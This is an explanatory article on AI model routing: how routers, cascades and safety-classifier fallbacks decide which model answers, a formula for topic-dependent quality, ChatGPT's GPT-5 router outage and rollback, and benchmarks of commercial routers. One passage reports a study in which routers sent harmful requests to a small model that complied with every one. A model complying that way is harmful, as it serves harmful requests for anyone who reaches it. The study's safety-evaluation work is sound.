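# Model routing and content-dependent quality: when the question decides which AI model answers

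## What a model router does and how it makes quality depend on the question

Model routing means running several AI models behind one product and letting software, called the router, choose which of them answers each request. The models it can choose from are its roster. A roster usually mixes cheap, fast models with more expensive and more capable ones. It often includes a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers and so takes more time and money. The motive for routing is mostly cost. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of the field, opens with the dilemma that large models waste resources on simple questions while small models may fail at hard ones. The best-known case is ChatGPT, where OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a fast model, a reasoning model and a router between them.

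A model router may send two questions typed into the same box to models of unequal quality. If its choice depends on a question's topic, wording or length, so does the quality of the answer. This can happen even when none of the available models is weak on the topic.

### From the text box to the answer

Before any model works on a question, a safety classifier, which is a smaller automated system, may check whether the text falls in a restricted category. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs such classifiers on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A request that passes goes to the router, which takes the text, sometimes with the earlier conversation, and returns the name of a model.

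The chosen model runs on many machines, so a load balancer spreads the requests over them. The machines form groups called server pools, each running the model in one configuration, such as one for very long inputs. The model then writes an answer, which a classifier may also check.

This order is simplified, and products merge or skip stages. A developer who names a model in a request to a provider's programming interface (API) doesn't need a router, but the request still passes through the classifiers and the load balancer. Faults at these later stages also matter. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that, from 5 August 2025, a fault sent some requests that named Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and, as InfoQ (2025) reported, 16% in the worst hour.

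### Routers, cascades and fallbacks

A router in the strict sense decides once which model will answer, before any model begins. It uses only the question and whatever information its designers have given it about the models, such as price, speed or speciality. It therefore has to predict which questions a cheaper model would get wrong.

In a cascade, the cheap model answers first, a second component scores that answer, and the system either returns it or sends the question to a stronger model. Sending a question to the stronger model is called escalation, in both cascades and routers. FrugalGPT, one of the cascades that Moslem and Kelleher describe, works through a fixed list of models. A small scoring model rates each answer, and the user gets the first one that clears a threshold. Escalation in a cascade adds delay and duplicates work, because the system discards at least one answer before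 returning another. The system can also return a wrong answer if the scorer rates it too highly. The experiments in the survey give little reason to rely on the cheap model alone to score its own answers, because when researchers simply asked models how confident they were, the stated confidence matched correctness poorly.

Fallback usually runs in the opposite direction. A safety classifier flags a request, regardless of its difficulty, and another model, usually a less capable one, answers in place of the model the user chose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 receives it. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes fallback from a refusal by the model itself, because developers see both labeled "refusal". A fallback gives the user an ordinary-looking answer from a different model, rather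 than a refusal from the one they chose.

Products combine these mechanisms. They can run a question through a classifier, send it to a cheap model based on the router's prediction, and then send it to a stronger one if the first answer is poor.

### What sets off a change of model

Most routing research studies systems that choose a model by the predicted difficulty of the question. Some systems train a classifier to estimate difficulty, and others use rules of thumb. Moslem and Kelleher list four such rules, based on text length, word rarity, idiomatic language and syntactic complexity. All four depend on how someone writes, so two people with the same problem can differ on every one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the GPT-5 router also responded to explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

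When a safety classifier flags a request as involving a restricted topic, the request goes to a different model. Besides biology, the categories in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* include the development of frontier language models and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Harmless requests that a classifier flags (false positives) also change models.

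A router can also use technical attributes of a request, such as the length of the input, whether an image is attached, and whether the request needs a tool such as web search. Length can affect routing both as a rough sign of difficulty and as an engineering constraint, because some server pools exist only to handle long inputs.

Other triggers don't depend on what the user asks, and usage limits are the most common. Under the rules in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, subscribers to two of the paid plans could send 160 messages in three hours before their chats switched to a mini version of the model. Limits for free users could vary with the market, system conditions and individual usage. Under the later rules in OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, when a subscriber on the $200 plan uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium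 setting. The plan also matters, since free users get GPT-5.6 Luna whatever they ask. A provider may also flag an account for suspected misuse and restrict it, which makes the next answer worse even if the question is harmless. Server load is another possible trigger, although Anthropic, in a statement quoted by InfoQ, denies ever lowering quality because of demand or time of day.

The two groups of triggers overlap. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces can turn on OpenAI's "Redirect Auto Router to Thinking mini" setting, which sends reasoning requests to a smaller reasoning model. Administrators make this choice without regard to any question, but it affects only the requests that the router would have sent to the full reasoning model, so the loss in quality falls on the topics the router had classified as hard.

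### A formula for quality on a topic

Suppose a product sends each question that users ask on some topic t to either a weak model or a strong one. A model scores 1 on a question if it would answer correctly and 0 if it wouldn't. Let x be the strong model's score minus the weak model's, so x is 1 if only the strong model is right, 0 if the two do equally well, and −1 if only the weak model is right. Let r be 1 if the question goes to the strong model and 0 if it goes to the weak one. The score of the answer the user receives is then the weak model's score plus r times x.

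The average over the topic is the weak model's accuracy plus the average of r·x. The average of a product equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance, so the quality on topic t is

Q = w + e·g + Cov(r, x)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy on the topic, e the share of questions that the router escalates, and g the strong model's average gain. Commercial rosters often hold many more than two models, but a two-model simplification is a close approximation. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), Wang, White and colleagues compared rosters of different sizes drawn from 26 models, assuming a router with perfect knowledge of each question's difficulty. The best pair was always within one percentage point of the best roster of any size.

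The covariance term measures the router's skill. If a weak model gets 70 of 100 questions right and a strong one gets 90, including all 70 that the weak model gets right, escalation helps on 20 questions. A router that escalates those 20 scores 90. A router that escalates 20 questions at random will, on average, include four of them and score 74. The first router's covariance is the 16-point difference, and the random router's is zero. A router that escalates 20 questions on which the strong model adds nothing does worse than chance, with a score of 70 and a covariance of −4 points.

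The third term of the formula also appears in the statistics of medical trials. Li and Imai (2024), in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning*, study rules that use patients' characteristics to decide who gets a treatment. They compare the average outcome under such a rule with the average outcome of treating the same share of patients at random. The difference equals the covariance between the rule's decision and the patient's individual gain from treatment. In routing, the patients are questions and the treatment is the strong model. Li and Imai's result also implies that the covariance cannot exceed the square root of e(1−e) times the standard deviation of x, so skillful routing can add the most when the router escalates about half of the questions and nothing when it sends them all to the same model.

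A router should be compared with random routing that escalates the same share of questions, because a router can outscore another just by using the strong model more often. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (Imai and Li, 2019) gives an example in which a rule that treats 80% of people beats a rule that treats 20%, although the first does worse than random selection and the second does better. With the 100 questions above, a router that escalates 80 and scores 82 looks better than one that escalates 20 and scores 80, but random routing would have scored 86 and 74 respectively. The first router leads by two points because it calls the strong model four times as often, and it wastes some of those calls.

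This is the reasoning behind the random-router baseline, which picks between two models by chance at the same average cost as the router being tested. Matching the cost also matches the share of questions each model gets, as long as each model's answers all cost about the same. This no longer holds when answers vary a lot in length.

A tester with direct access to both models can put the same question to each and measure x, apart from the noise of models answering differently on different tries. In medicine, nobody can observe x for an individual, because a patient either takes the drug or does not. The provider's ordinary logs don't show x either, because each past question was answered only by the model that the router picked.

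### Two topics, one roster

Suppose the strong model scores 90% and the weak model 70% on both topic A and topic B. The router sends 80% of the questions on A and 20% of those on B to the strong model. It picks at random within each topic, so the covariance is zero and the formula reduces to w + e·g, the weak model's score plus the escalation rate times the gap between the models. The system therefore scores 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86% on topic A and 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 74% on topic B.

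| Who answers | Topic A | Topic B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model only | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Strong model only | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Router, random within each topic | 86% | 74% | 12 |
| Router that finds every question where escalation helps | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Neither model has a 12-point gap between the topics. A tester who sees only the product would naturally conclude that "the model" is worse at B.

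Suppose an outage takes the strong model offline and every question goes to the weak one. Topic A loses 16 points and topic B loses 4. To users, the model seems to have suddenly become bad at A in particular, but A fell further because the router had been sending a larger share of A questions to the strong model.

An overall score can hide all of this. If users ask about A and B equally often, the router escalates half of all questions and the product scores 80%, the same as if the router had picked that half at random. An engineer who looks only at the average would conclude that the router is useless but harmless.

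Unequal escalation is a reason to look for a difference in quality, but it would be the opposite mistake to treat it as proof of one. In the last row of the table, the shares are still 80% and 20%, but the gap is gone because the router escalates the B questions that the strong model answers better. This again assumes that the strong model never fails where the weak one succeeds.

Most real comparisons between two topics, or two groups of users, mix two differences in quality. The model gap is the difference that remains when the same model answers both. The routing gap is the further difference that arises because the router sends the two to different models at different rates. If both models were ten points worse on B than in the example, B would score 64% and trail A by 22 points, of which 10 are model gap and 12 are routing gap. When the strong model's gain differs between the topics,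 the model gap depends on which model the tester holds fixed. A fair convention is to hold the mix of models fixed at the average of the two escalation shares. The routing gap is then the difference in shares times the average gain, plus any difference in covariance. The covariance difference counts as part of the routing gap because it also disappears when a single model answers everything.

A routing gap need not come from a mistake. Suppose the strong model instead gains 30 points on A and only 10 on B, and the router still sends it 80% of A questions and 20% of B questions. The router now adds 24 points on A and 2 on B, or 13 on average, while a router that escalated half of all questions at random would add 10. By the usual standard it is a good router, although it has only learned to tell the topics apart, and its three-point advantage comes from treating them unequally. Moslem and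 Kelleher warn that if hard questions cluster in certain languages, specialist fields or writing styles, routing to reduce cost could unintentionally give groups of users unequal service.

The same arithmetic applies to fallbacks, starting from the strong model. If a safety classifier flags 30% of the questions on one topic and 1% on another, and the replacement model is 20 points weaker on both, the first topic loses 6 points and the second loses 0.2. This assumes the classifier flags questions at random within each topic. If it mainly flags the more technical questions, and the strong model's lead is widest on those, the covariance is negative and the first topic loses more than 6 points.

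### Where the two models score alike

Everything in the formula apart from w depends on x, so a router can do little harm where the two models give equally good answers. Some rosters now include cheap and expensive models of nearly equal quality. On the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, a mix of tasks from coding to office work, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash came within 1.6 points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and cost 96% less. With that pair, escalation shares of 80% and 20% would produce a routing gap of about one point.

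An average can understate the gap on hard questions, however. On the questions that at least half of the 26 models failed, Opus 5 led by 7.2 points, with a margin of error of 7.6. Its lead on these questions may be several times its average lead, or it may have no lead at all, and the sample is too small to tell.

The strong model's lead should also shrink again on the hardest questions. Wang and colleagues use the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer follows an S-shaped curve that depends only on ability minus difficulty. The lead peaks at a difficulty halfway between the two models' abilities and shrinks on either side, because both models pass the easy questions and fail the hardest. If the abilities are 1 and −1, the lead is 46 percentage points at difficulty 0 and only 4 at difficulty 4 or −4. Routing therefore matters most for questions that are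 moderately difficult for the models in use.

Routing between two models with the same average score can still change quality, because the models may fail on different questions. Suppose two models each score 80%, and each correctly answers 10% of all the questions that the other gets wrong. A router that sends half of the questions to each model could then score anywhere from 70% to 90%. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Moslem and Kelleher conclude that well-designed routers can beat the best single model by exploiting such differences, while Wang and colleagues found that accounting for specialisation barely improved their predictions of which model would answer which question. The second result rests on newer models and is probably the better guide when a router chooses between one cheap and one expensive general-purpose model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation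 can still matter among the strongest models and did matter in an older, more varied set.

Older rosters also had wide gaps in accuracy, and their size depended on which two models the router chose between. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported an accuracy of 55% for GPT-5's reasoning model without web access, 46% for the fast model and 22% for the mini reasoning model. If the reasoning model answered 80% of one kind of question and 20% of another, the routing gap would be about 5 points with the fast model answering the rest, and about 20 points with the mini model answering them. The mini model did better on wrong answers, giving 26% against the reasoning model's 40%, because it left about half of the questions unanswered.

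## Routing by predicted difficulty: the GPT-5 router in ChatGPT

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT subscribers picked a model from a menu that included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this menu a "very confusing mess", as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in place of all five and had a router choose the model.

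### How the router chose

In its system card, OpenAI describes the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3. The router therefore took over a choice that subscribers had made themselves by switching between GPT-4o and o3. Once a user reached the usage limit, mini versions replaced both models. The router did not select the slower GPT-5 Pro, which users had to choose themselves, or the very small "nano" model, which OpenAI offered only to developers.

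According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent. OpenAI kept training it on data from real use that showed when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and whether answers were correct.

The records of users switching models are especially useful because ordinary logs hold only one model's answer to each question. When a user distrusts a fast answer and asks the reasoning model the same question, the logs hold both models' answers. But only paying users could select the reasoning model from the menu at launch, and users who are convinced by a fluent wrong answer have no reason to switch. Measured correctness can help identify some of the errors these records miss in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer,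 but probably far fewer in legal or personal advice. OpenAI has not explained how it combined the three signals. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the router's architecture among the things OpenAI did not disclose.

The phrase "think hard about this" worked as an instruction to the router. OpenAI told paying users that they could type something like it "to ensure reasoning is used", so it was closer to an override than to another sign of difficulty. It could change which model answered without changing the substance of the question. Two subscribers with the same algebra problem could get answers of different quality because only one of them knew to add the phrase.

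OpenAI didn't report in its announcement how often the router escalated or how often it was right to. The benchmark scores there come from models running at high reasoning effort, which OpenAI describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. So even with a working router, someone using the default product should have expected lower scores than the published ones.

### The outage of 7 August

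The router failed on its first day. In a post on 8 August, Altman wrote that "the autoswitcher broke and was out of commission for a chunk of the day", so "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduces the post.

This confirms a fault, its date and its effect on quality. Altman didn't give the hours, the share of users affected or the model that answered while the switch was down. The fast model is the most likely candidate, because a switch stuck on the reasoning model would have made ChatGPT slower and given little reason to call it dumber. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* attributes to Altman's posts the more specific claim that some queries weren't properly routed to the reasoning model. That is a reasonable reading, but he doesn't say so in the words the article quotes.

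VentureBeat described a router that assigned prompts to regular, mini, nano and pro variants. This doesn't match the system card, in which nano is a model for developers and Pro is a setting that users choose. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined the results, causing contradictions. He said he couldn't confirm this, and OpenAI describes a router that picks one model or the other. Some users suspected deliberate deception, but nobody produced evidence of it.

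Users also posted examples of mistakes. In one screenshot that VentureBeat describes, GPT-5 got the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11 wrong (x is 0.79). The outage could explain the error, but so could a working router that classified the problem as easy and left it with the fast model, or a usage limit that had moved the user to a mini model. OpenAI had also warned that full reasoning might take a few days to reach free users, so some of them may not have had access to a reasoning model yet. The reasoning model also makes errors. Without knowing which model answered, nobody can determine from a screenshot which explanation is correct.

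### Why hard questions lost the most

If the fast model answered everything during the outage, its replies to small talk were almost as good as usual. The router rarely sends a greeting or a request for a birthday message to the reasoning model, and the answer is hardly better when it does. Good answers to multi-step mathematics problems depend far more on the reasoning model.

OpenAI hasn't published the real values, so these numbers are invented. The fast model solves 40% of the mathematics problems that users send, and the reasoning model solves 90%. The router normally escalates 80% of the problems, without regard to which would benefit most, so ChatGPT solves 80% overall. During the outage the fast model answers everything, and ChatGPT solves 40%. For small talk, the router normally escalates 1% of messages, and the reasoning model scores two points higher on those, so the outage lowers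 the small-talk average by 0.02 points. If mathematics makes up 2% of traffic and small talk the rest, the average over all messages falls by less than one point. A company that watched only that average could miss a fault that had halved accuracy in mathematics.

A tester using ChatGPT that day would have recorded 40% and concluded that GPT-5 was poor at mathematics. That would have been true only of the fast model. The reasoning model could still solve 90% of the problems, but the router wasn't sending them to it. If the tester had repeated the test after the repair, the score would have doubled, although nobody had retrained either model. Developers could avoid the problem by using the reasoning model directly through OpenAI's API. Paying users who had selected that model by hand were probably unaffected too, although this isn't clear from Altman's post.

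The damage would have been smaller in subjects where the two models were closer, as they were on the short factual questions of SimpleQA.

### A working router with a badly placed threshold

In the same post, Altman announced "interventions to how the decision boundary works", which were separate from the outage and should help users get the right model more often. The decision boundary separates the questions that the router escalates from those that it leaves with the fast model. A router can rank questions by difficulty well and still escalate too many or too few of them.

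Suppose a router receives 100 questions and correctly estimates, for each one, the chance that reasoning would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The chance is 80% for 10 questions, 30% for another 30 and 1% for the remaining 60. For simplicity, suppose also that reasoning never makes an answer worse.

| Router escalates when the estimated chance is above | Questions escalated | Extra right answers |
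|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 8 |
| 20% | 40 | 17 |
| 0% | 100 | 17.6 |
| (Router down) | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% more than doubles the benefit. Lowering it further to zero adds almost nothing and requires sixty more calls to the reasoning model. Comparison with a random router wouldn't reveal the problem with the 50% threshold, because routing ten questions at random would gain fewer than two right answers, which makes the eight gained at that threshold look excellent.

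The right threshold depends on how much a correct answer matters. Lowering it from 50% to 20% takes a little over three calls to the reasoning model for each extra right answer. A user checking a tax calculation would happily wait for that, but someone settling a trivial argument might not. OpenAI pays for the computing while the user does the waiting, so they can reasonably want different thresholds.

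A misplaced threshold also causes a different pattern of errors from an outage. With the threshold at 50%, the ten plainly difficult questions still get the reasoning model, and all the extra errors are among the thirty in the middle, which look easier than they are. An outage hurts both groups, and the plainly difficult questions most. Short problems with a trap in them, such as subtracting 5.11 from 5.9, seem likely to belong to the middle group. With a misplaced threshold, ChatGPT could therefore handle a long proof but fail at a subtraction.

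Altman didn't say which way OpenAI moved the boundary. The company announced the change together with the repair, so comparing ChatGPT's answers on 7 August with those from the following days can't separate the effects of the two.

### Repairs and manual control

Altman promised that ChatGPT would show more clearly which model was answering and make it easier to turn on reasoning manually. He also doubled the GPT-5 message limits for subscribers to the $20 Plus plan and let them switch back to GPT-4o. Only the first two measures address routing. A visible model name lets users notice a poor choice and a manual control lets them correct it, whether an outage or a badly set threshold caused it.

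OpenAI delivered the manual control more fully than the visibility. In September 2025 it added a setting for how long the reasoning model should think. But in mid-2026, ChatGPT didn't always show when it had switched a question from GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model at the time, to GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI acknowledged on a help page that the sign could be missing if the reasoning was brief. Users who selected Thinking themselves always saw the sign. They also got a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, than users whose questions ChatGPT had switched automatically.

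### The December 2025 rollback

On 11 December 2025, four months after the launch, OpenAI removed automatic switching for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could select Thinking from the tools menu. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it made the change "to maximize choice".

WIRED reported a less flattering explanation, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The two accounts are compatible, since people who dislike waiting may both complain and leave. The claim about daily users comes from one unnamed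 source and includes no figure, but OpenAI's later behavior makes it more believable. In January 2026 the company shortened GPT-5.2's default thinking time because, it said, users preferred faster responses.

Cost may have mattered as well. Shortly after the launch, Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The Decoder points out that each answer from a reasoning model costs OpenAI more, and that free users pay no subscription fee. The role of cost is an inference from these figures, since neither OpenAI nor WIRED's source gave it as the reason.

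If a free user never opened the tools menu, the new default sent all their questions to the fast model, as the broken switch had apparently done in August. GPT-5.2 Instant was better than the fast model used that summer, so the answers were not necessarily as bad as they had been then, but quality dropped for the same kind of question. The rollback also ended the automatic transfer of these users' conversations when they showed signs of distress.

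### The dispute over automatic choice

The best evidence for automatic routing is Altman's figure that under 1% of free users used a reasoning model when they had to find one themselves. OpenAI Academy's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the company's training material for workplaces, promised that users would no longer need to choose the "right" model. The Decoder argues that most people don't know that ChatGPT contains models of different ability, and that those who do often can't match them to a question. They are also used to software in which faster is better and may treat a delay as a fault even when a correct answer requires it, so on this view OpenAI should have taught them to wait.

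Providers have their own reasons to use routing. You told Goldman that it lets a company keep using older models for facts that rarely change, so the money spent on training them isn't wasted. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, added that a company can upgrade one model without retraining the others. These savings reach users only if the provider passes them on.

The rise from 1% to 7% means that more people received answers from a reasoning model, but it doesn't show how many of those answers were better than the fast model's would have been. If both models would have been right, the user gained nothing from the longer wait. People who preferred quick replies may often have been right that their questions didn't need a reasoning model.

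Users also know things that a router can't read from the text. A question about a drug dose may come from curiosity or concern a sick child, and the wording can be the same. Someone comparing answers over several weeks needs the same model each time, and a developer looking for a bug needs to know which model produced it. The backlash that Goldman describes was largely about losing this control over which model answers. When a router chooses badly without showing its choice, the user can't tell that the choice needs correcting.

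Manual choice also leads to unequal quality. The answer depends on whether the person knows that the better setting exists and remembers to use it, instead of on the software's estimate of the question's difficulty. Quality can also change within a setting. When OpenAI shortened the default thinking time on 10 January 2026, it accidentally shortened the longer Extended setting too, and people who chose Extended got less reasoning than before until OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

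Automatic routing with a manual override seems the better default for accuracy, because it helps people who would never choose a model themselves and lets others correct the router's choice. Paying subscribers had this combination for about a year. The remaining objection is delay, and OpenAI evidently decided that delay mattered more than accuracy in a free product used mostly for light questions.

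### Which plans still switch automatically

OpenAI withdrew automatic switching from its individual subscribers in stages. In March 2026 it moved the feature from the main menu to a settings panel. From June, users could choose in settings whether Instant would move to the Medium reasoning level when a question required it. On 14 September 2026 OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users worldwide, without giving a reason.

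| ChatGPT plan | Does a hard question get more reasoning automatically? |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | No, the user has to select Think |
| Plus and Pro | No, the user has to select a reasoning level |
| Business | Yes, while Instant is selected and the "Higher intelligence" setting is on |
| Enterprise and Edu | No, except in workspaces set up for specialized medical routing |

The Business entry comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, which warns that automatic reasoning may use up a customer's reasoning allowance even while Instant is selected. Under the GPT-5.5 rules of mid-2026, automatic switches did not count toward the limits on manual use. The exception for medical workspaces comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

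The automatic step in Business also differs from the one in the GPT-5 router. With GPT-6 selected, a single model, GPT-6 Sol, handles every level from Instant to Extra High, so a hard question gets more thinking time from the same model. OpenAI said at the GPT-5 launch that it planned to merge the fast and reasoning models into one. Even with one model, answer quality can still depend on the question, because software selects which questions get more thinking time. If it selects wrongly on a topic, the answers on that topic will be worse, as they would be with two models.

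ChatGPT's voice mode also still chooses models automatically by difficulty. Since September 2026, the model that handles the conversation has been able to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or to reason through a harder question. On plans where difficulty no longer triggers a switch, ChatGPT still switches models automatically for safety or after a user reaches a limit, so a Plus subscriber who leaves it on Instant can still get an answer from another model.

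## What routers respond to when they misjudge difficulty

OpenAI has published little about which questions ChatGPT's router sent to a more capable model, so most of the evidence on what routers respond to comes from systems that return the name of the model they picked. A tester can give such a router an easy question and check whether it still picks the expensive model.

### Easy questions on subjects that look hard

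Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) ran this check in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* on three open-source routers from the RouteLLM project. The routers had learned from about 80,000 votes by people comparing pairs of chatbot answers, plus 120,000 synthetic examples. Each chose between GPT-4o and a much smaller open model. The test questions included one-step arithmetic, beginners' programming exercises and translation requests from real chats. The researchers called a question "simple" if the small model would answer it as well as GPT-4o.

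They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon, one choosing between two Llama models and the other between two Claude models. The table gives the share of questions that went to the stronger model.

| Questions | Three open-source routers | Amazon, Llama models | Amazon, Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple programming | 92–100% | 32% | 30% |
| Easy LeetCode problems | 99.8–100% | 24% | 7% |
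| One-step arithmetic | 98–100% | 70% | 64% |
| Translation | 94–100% | 65% | 80% |
| Writing | 20–55% | 75% | 70% |

The open-source routers apparently responded to a question's category rather than its difficulty. Short factual questions were an exception, since the router that Kassem and colleagues studied most closely didn't send all of them to GPT-4o. Amazon's routers did much better on programming questions but still sent most arithmetic questions to the stronger model.

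The clearest evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Kassem and colleagues added words from mathematics or programming to questions about writing, role-play and science that had gone to the small model. The router changed its choice for 98% of them. Changing the threshold didn't fix the problem. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of mathematics questions going to GPT-4o from 100% to 0%, and role-play questions moved to the small model as well.

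Sending an easy sum to GPT-4o wastes money but doesn't make the answer worse. However, a company with a fixed budget then has fewer strong-model calls left for other subjects, so the quality of those answers falls. Misrouting can also affect safety. Two of the three open-source routers sent at least 92% of a set of harmful requests to the small model, Mistral 7B. It complied with all of them, while GPT-4o refused every one that came without a sophisticated attack.

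The arithmetic and simple programming sets had only 50 questions each. The claim that the small model was good enough is more likely to be true for arithmetic than for LeetCode, where a small model from 2024 can fail even easy problems. The routers are also old. Kassem and colleagues suspect that the training data caused the bias, because most of its programming and mathematics examples seemed to favor the strong model, but they didn't label enough of the data to confirm this.

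### Six commercial routers against random choice

Routing has since become a large business. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, which offers a router and access to hundreds of models, for more than $8 billion. Later that month, Wang and colleagues tested OpenRouter's router and five others, in 14 settings altogether. All six are on sale or free to use, and their developers make ambitious claims for them. Microsoft, for example, promises on its *Model Router* page to send each prompt to "the most suitable underlying LLM".

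The test set had 800 questions, 100 from each of eight categories: programming, following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics, factual questions, office work, tool use, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Wang and colleagues gave each router the text of a question and noted which model it picked. They then got that model's answer themselves and graded it, so that costs and scores were comparable across routers. They had also run 26 models on every question, which gave them a measure of its difficulty.

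Their random-router baseline chose between Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by chance, in the proportion that matched the commercial router's cost. The idea comes from Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024), whose *RouterBench* collected over 405,000 model answers for testing routers. According to Wang and colleagues, no trained router beat random choice on RouterBench either.

| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Difference from random router, in points |
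|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter Auto, medium | $42.95 | 76.1% | −5.5 ± 2.1 |
| OpenRouter Auto, high | $68.83 | 77.9% | −4.0 ± 2.0 |
| OpenRouter Auto, extra high | $59.04 | 78.5% | −3.3 ± 2.0 |
| OpenRouter Auto beta, medium | $9.54 | 73.5% | −7.7 ± 2.5 |
| OpenRouter Auto beta, high | $23.50 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.5 |
| OpenRouter Auto beta, extra high | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 |
| Microsoft Azure, balanced | $15.69 | 72.8% | −8.4 ± 2.6 |
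| Microsoft Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.7 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 |
| Nadir, two models | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 |
| Nadir, three models | $114.83 | 80.6% | −1.8 ± 1.2 |
| Orca, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 |

No setting beat the random router, and 13 of the 14 did worse by more than the margin of error. The exception, vLLM's router, had an advantage because it was set up with training questions from the same benchmarks. With a budget of $10 per thousand questions, the random router scored 81.2%, higher than any commercial setting at any price, although its lead over Nadir is too small to mean much.

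This doesn't show that the routers chose badly among the models they had. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 are exceptionally good value, so a router that picks well from a worse set of models would still lose to them. Wang and colleagues also compared routers without Gemini 3.7 Flash to a random mix of two slightly older OpenAI models, and five of the 14 settings came within the margin of error of that mix. Even that baseline isn't fully fair, since Nadir could choose only among Claude models. A test of judgment alone would compare each router's choices with the same choices shuffled at random among the questions, which keeps its models and their shares fixed. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test, and they consider a poor set of models the likelier cause when a router loses to random choice.

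The paper is a preprint from Fastino Labs, which sells Pioneer, a platform for replacing expensive frontier models with small specialized ones. The company therefore benefits if general-purpose routers look poor. But some of the findings don't help the company's sales. The paper reports that models specialize too little for a router to exploit, and that the researchers' own router also failed to beat random choice.

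### How weakly the choices follow difficulty

The routers' individual choices are better evidence of their judgment than their accuracy scores are. Wang and colleagues defined a question's difficulty as the share of the 26 models that got it wrong, and ranked the models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. They compared the two rankings using a statistic called Goodman and Kruskal's gamma.

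Gamma is based on every pair of questions that differ in difficulty and went to models of different ability. It is the number of pairs in which the harder question went to the more capable model, minus the number in which it went to the less capable one, divided by the total number of these pairs. Gamma is 1 if the harder question always goes to the more capable model and about 0 if the router chooses at random. A gamma of 0.20 means that the harder question went to the more capable model in 60% of these pairs and to the less capable one in 40%.

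No commercial setting scored above 0.20, a pattern that Wang and colleagues call difficulty blindness. Microsoft's quality setting scored highest, at 0.18. OpenRouter's high setting scored −0.16, meaning it tended to send harder questions to weaker models. Some of the ability scores were approximate, but when the researchers randomly shifted those scores a thousand times, by up to five points each time, no router scored above 0.19.

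Results from an earlier benchmark, *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), seem to conflict with this. Lu, Liu and colleagues sorted 8,400 questions into easy, medium and hard by how many of 42 models answered them correctly. They found that GPT-5, Microsoft's router and Not Diamond spent significantly more on hard questions than easy ones. But they counted the actual price of each answer, and harder questions usually get longer answers, which cost more. Spending would therefore rise with difficulty even if a router sent every question to the same model.

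### Cheaper models for longer answers

In the test set of Wang and colleagues, questions with longer answers tended to be harder (gamma 0.52), so a router that followed difficulty would usually send them to stronger and more expensive models. In five of the 14 settings, these questions tended to go to cheaper models instead, a pattern Wang and colleagues call length reversal. It appeared in three OpenRouter settings and in the quality settings of Microsoft and Not Diamond, with gammas from −0.10 to −0.25. At −0.25, the question with the longer answer gets the cheaper model in about five pairs out of eight.

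The other nine settings showed no significant reversal. Nadir strongly favored expensive models for long answers, with gammas of 0.71 and 0.63 in its two settings, but its gamma with difficulty was only 0.12 in both. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, because a list of simple facts can be longer than a hard proof.

### One model per type of question

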